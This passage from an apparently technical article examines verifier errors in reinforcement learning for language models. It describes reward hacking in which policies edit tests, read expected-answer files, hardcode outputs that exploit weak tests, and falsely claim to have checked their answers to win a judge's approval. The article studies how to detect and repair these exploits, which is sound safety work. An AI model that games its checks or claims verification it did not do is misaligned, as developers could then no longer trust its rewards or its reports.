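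Correction also requires more labelled responses when the verifier is weaker. The paper's guarantee for estimating J to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about 610 correct and 610 incorrect responses when J is 0.6, and about 5,500 of each when J is 0.2. The guarantee is conservative, but the number of labels needed also grows as 1/J² under the usual confidence interval. Cai and colleagues found that the backward correction tolerated underestimated error rates but did worse with overestimated ones, which make the denominator too small. The forward correction was barely affected by a wrong FNR, as expected from its algebra.

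Both papers assume that the verifier's errors are random. If a shortcut always passes, the backward correction in the first example still gives it a reward of +1.17 every time, which is more than the average of 1 for correct responses. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either method against a false positive that the policy can exploit, and that the forward correction failed on wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes.

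### Repairing the environment

When a verifier has a fault that a model can exploit, a developer usually has to change the verifier. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tested a way to do this during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 160 steps on 256 small Python repositories with deliberate loopholes, such as editable tests or readable files of expected answers. The model had already seen examples of reward hacking, meaning passing the tests without solving the task.

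When a response passes, a detector looks for evidence such as edits to the tests, reads of answer files or a failure when the code runs again in a clean sandbox. The response keeps its reward, so the policy has no immediate reason to disguise the exploit. Meanwhile, a larger language model proposes a patch to the environment. The training system installs the patch only if it passes three checks:

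1. The task description and the scored tests stay intact.
2. The exploit no longer passes.
3. The reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

The last two checks also protect against the detector's mistakes. If the detector flags a valid solution, a patch would have to reject that solution while still accepting equivalent ones to pass them. In two of the runs, the detector started 448 repairs by mistake, and the checks blocked all of them.

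The table compares different responses to the same detector. Accuracy is the share of 120 new tasks that the policy solved honestly at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to a detected exploit | Hacking during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave the response out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
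| Repair this environment and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Two simpler responses also nearly eliminated hacking, so most of the fall from 36.9% came from having a good detector. Repair also improved accuracy. Withholding rewards penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, and most of those valid solutions were slow programs that timed out in the clean sandbox. Removing tasks left only 5 of the 256 by step 55. Repair's advantage over leaving responses out was just significant across tasks (p = 0.043), but each condition seems to have had a single training run, so the advantage could partly reflect luck in training.

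The timing of repairs mattered. Repairs before training fixed only nine repositories directly, because the initial policy didn't yet find most loopholes. Copying those repairs to similar repositories secured 192 of the 256 repositories and raised accuracy to 41.7%. Very late repairs worked badly. Once the policy had learned to hack, repairs cut hacking on the training tasks from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the policy still hacked in 85.7% of its attempts on new, unrepaired tasks.

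The detector could miss a program that passed only because the tests were weak. On one number problem, a policy learned to return 1 for every input one less than a power of two. That was right for 3 and 7, the only such numbers in the public tests, but wrong for 15. For 32 tasks of this kind, Lu and colleagues generated new inputs and made tests from those on which accepted programs disagreed. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. The new tests took their expected outputs from a reference solution, which many real tasks lack. The experiments also covered only one small policy and single-turn edits in Python.

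*The Verification Horizon* reports a similar result with a larger system. Filtering out badly specified tasks and monitoring agents' behaviour cut the share of tasks solved by hacking from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves. This claim goes further than the evidence supports, since some leaky test suites did little harm, but it is a good reason to plan for repairs during training. The team also found that tasks the policy never solved were more often badly specified, so a developer should check the tests on such tasks before concluding that the tasks are hard.

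### Why better checkers bring small gains

Adding a second opinion on rejections is often easier than replacing a checker. Suppose a rule checker has a TPR of 0.80 and no false positives, and a second verifier rechecks everything it rejects. If the second verifier accepts 93% of the correct responses in that group and 3% of the incorrect ones, as TinyV did in the earlier test, the combined rates are:

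TPR = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.93 = 0.986

FPR = 0 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.03

Youden's index J rises from 0.80 to 0.96. If errors are random and the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, training needs about 16% fewer updates. If training would have levelled off anyway, the final accuracy hardly changes.

The published gains are about as modest. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time. Replacing the checker Math-Verify with xVerify, which is much more accurate on benchmarks, added only 0.8 points.

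Adding a second verifier can also introduce exploitable false positives into a system that had none. In Cai and colleagues' results table, replacing the rule checker with an LLM judge lowered accuracy for all four models. If a rule checker rejects too many correct answers, I think a developer should first fix its parsing, then add a second verifier to recheck its rejections, and replace it with an LLM judge only if those steps fail.

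### Is there a numerical threshold?

The clearest boundary is J = 0, but for random errors the theory sets no minimum above it.

Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which LLM judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. This doesn't justify a general rule that a judge needs 90% accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't determine J. An accuracy of 81% means a J of 0.62 if half of the responses are correct, but J could be anything from −0.10 to 0.79 if only a tenth are. If J was 0.62, random errors would not explain the harm, and the judges' errors probably favoured some kind of response. Even in this study, the boundary could lie anywhere between 81% and 92%.

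Other results rule out a universal cut-off for J. Policies have learned well with a J of 0.2 when errors were random, and collapsed with a much higher initial J when errors were exploitable. J can also rank two verifiers in the wrong order. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, AceMath-7B-RM had a J of 0.59 and another reward model had 0.46, yet under Dr. GRPO both policies did better when trained with the second model. This may be because the wrong responses used to measure J were synthetic.

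A developer can still calculate a minimum J for one project. If training with the best available verifier levels off after 400 updates and the budget allows 1,000, a J of 0.4 should be enough for an algorithm whose speed is proportional to J. The lower end of J's interval should be above 0.4. The calculation is useful only if the errors are close to random and the policy stays stable for all 1,000 updates.

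### Precision or Youden's index?

The conflicting advice mentioned earlier comes from Plesner and colleagues, who put precision first, and Rad and colleagues, who prefer to maximize J.

Precision matters because a policy can learn to produce false positives. On hard prompts, false positives also slow learning more than false negatives do. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the small judge that trained a poor policy had a high TPR but low precision.

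The case for J is that precision doesn't measure how many correct responses the verifier rejects. Suppose 20% of responses are correct. A verifier with a TPR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.001 has a precision of 96%, but it rejects every response in 85% of groups of eight. One with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a precision of 69%, but it rejects every response in only 9% of groups. J is 0.1 for the first verifier and 0.8 for the second.

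J is a better guide to GRPO training than precision when the verifier's errors are random, but neither is enough when the errors can be exploited. In the earlier example, precision was 95% and J was 0.89 even though a shortcut appeared in 1% of responses, so a developer needs to look for the shortcut directly.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to train a policy with an LLM judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 and accepts those scoring at least 0.5. The policy is correct 30% of the time. Human labelers identify 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses, each to a different prompt. The judge accepts 176 of the correct ones and 36 of the incorrect ones, so its TPR is 0.88, its FPR is 0.18 and its J is 0.70 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.77). The judge looks fit to use on that evidence alone.

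The developer then separates the responses that end with a claim to have checked the answer from the rest. The last two columns are calculated after reweighting the sample to match the policy's real accuracy of 30%.

| Response | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted | J | Correct overall | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim of checking | 139 of 160 | 7 of 140 | 0.82 | 33% | 32% |
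| Claims to have checked | 37 of 40 | 29 of 60 | 0.44 | 22% | 58% |

J is positive for both types, but the judge accepts the less accurate type almost twice as often. The policy can raise its reward by claiming to have checked every answer.

Reruns help identify the cause. When the judge runs again, it changes its verdict on 12 of the 400 responses (3%), and on only 2 of the 60 incorrect responses that claim a check. If it were accepting about half of those 60 at random, roughly 30 verdicts would have changed. The error is repeatable, so majority voting won't remove it.

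Calibration shows the same fault. Accepted responses have an average score of 0.90 with or without a claim of checking, but 89% of those without the claim are correct, compared with only 35% of those with it. Recalibrating all scores together would lower 0.90 to about 0.68, the share of all accepted responses that are correct, and both types would still get the same reward.

A single backward correction would fail for the same reason. Correcting each type of response with its own error rates would work on average, because (*r* − FPR)/J would average 0.33 for the ordinary responses and 0.22 for those that claim a check. But that correction depends on only 60 incorrect responses of the second type, and it would stop working if the policy found a more persuasive claim.

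I would repair this judge. The developer could delete claims of checking before the judge reads the responses, then measure the judge again on fresh responses. If it now accepts 10% of incorrect responses that had such claims instead of 48%, and nothing else changes, it accepts 28% of all responses that had such claims and 32% of the others. The more accurate type then earns more again, and the developer can start training and collect new labels at later checkpoints. If the repair changes little, the judge shouldn't provide the reward.

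Other measurements would have led elsewhere:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| J is 0.70, and more accurate types of response earn more | Use the judge |
| Errors look random within each subject, but J is 0.9 in algebra and 0.4 in geometry | Correct each subject with its own rates |
| Reruns disagree on 15% of responses | Find the cause, or average several runs |
| Scores keep the right order, but the cut-off rejects most correct responses | Move the cut-off |
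| J's interval is −0.05 to 0.10, even after repair | Reject the judge |

The unrepaired judge might still be useful for other tasks, such as collecting examples for fine-tuning, where precision matters most. The judge accepts about 390 of 1,000 responses, of which 264 (68%) are correct. Without changing the judge, the developer can discard every accepted response that claims a check, which leaves 233, of which 209 (89%) are correct. This loses 55 correct examples but removes most of the wrong ones.

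For best-of-N selection with eight responses per prompt, assume for simplicity that every prompt is equally hard and that the developer picks at random among the responses the judge accepts, or among all eight if it accepts none. The success rate rises from 30% with one attempt to about 67% with eight. It rises to about 80% if the developer also counts responses that claim a check was done as rejected. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy doesn't make false claims more often, but it would if the developer later trained it on the selected responses.
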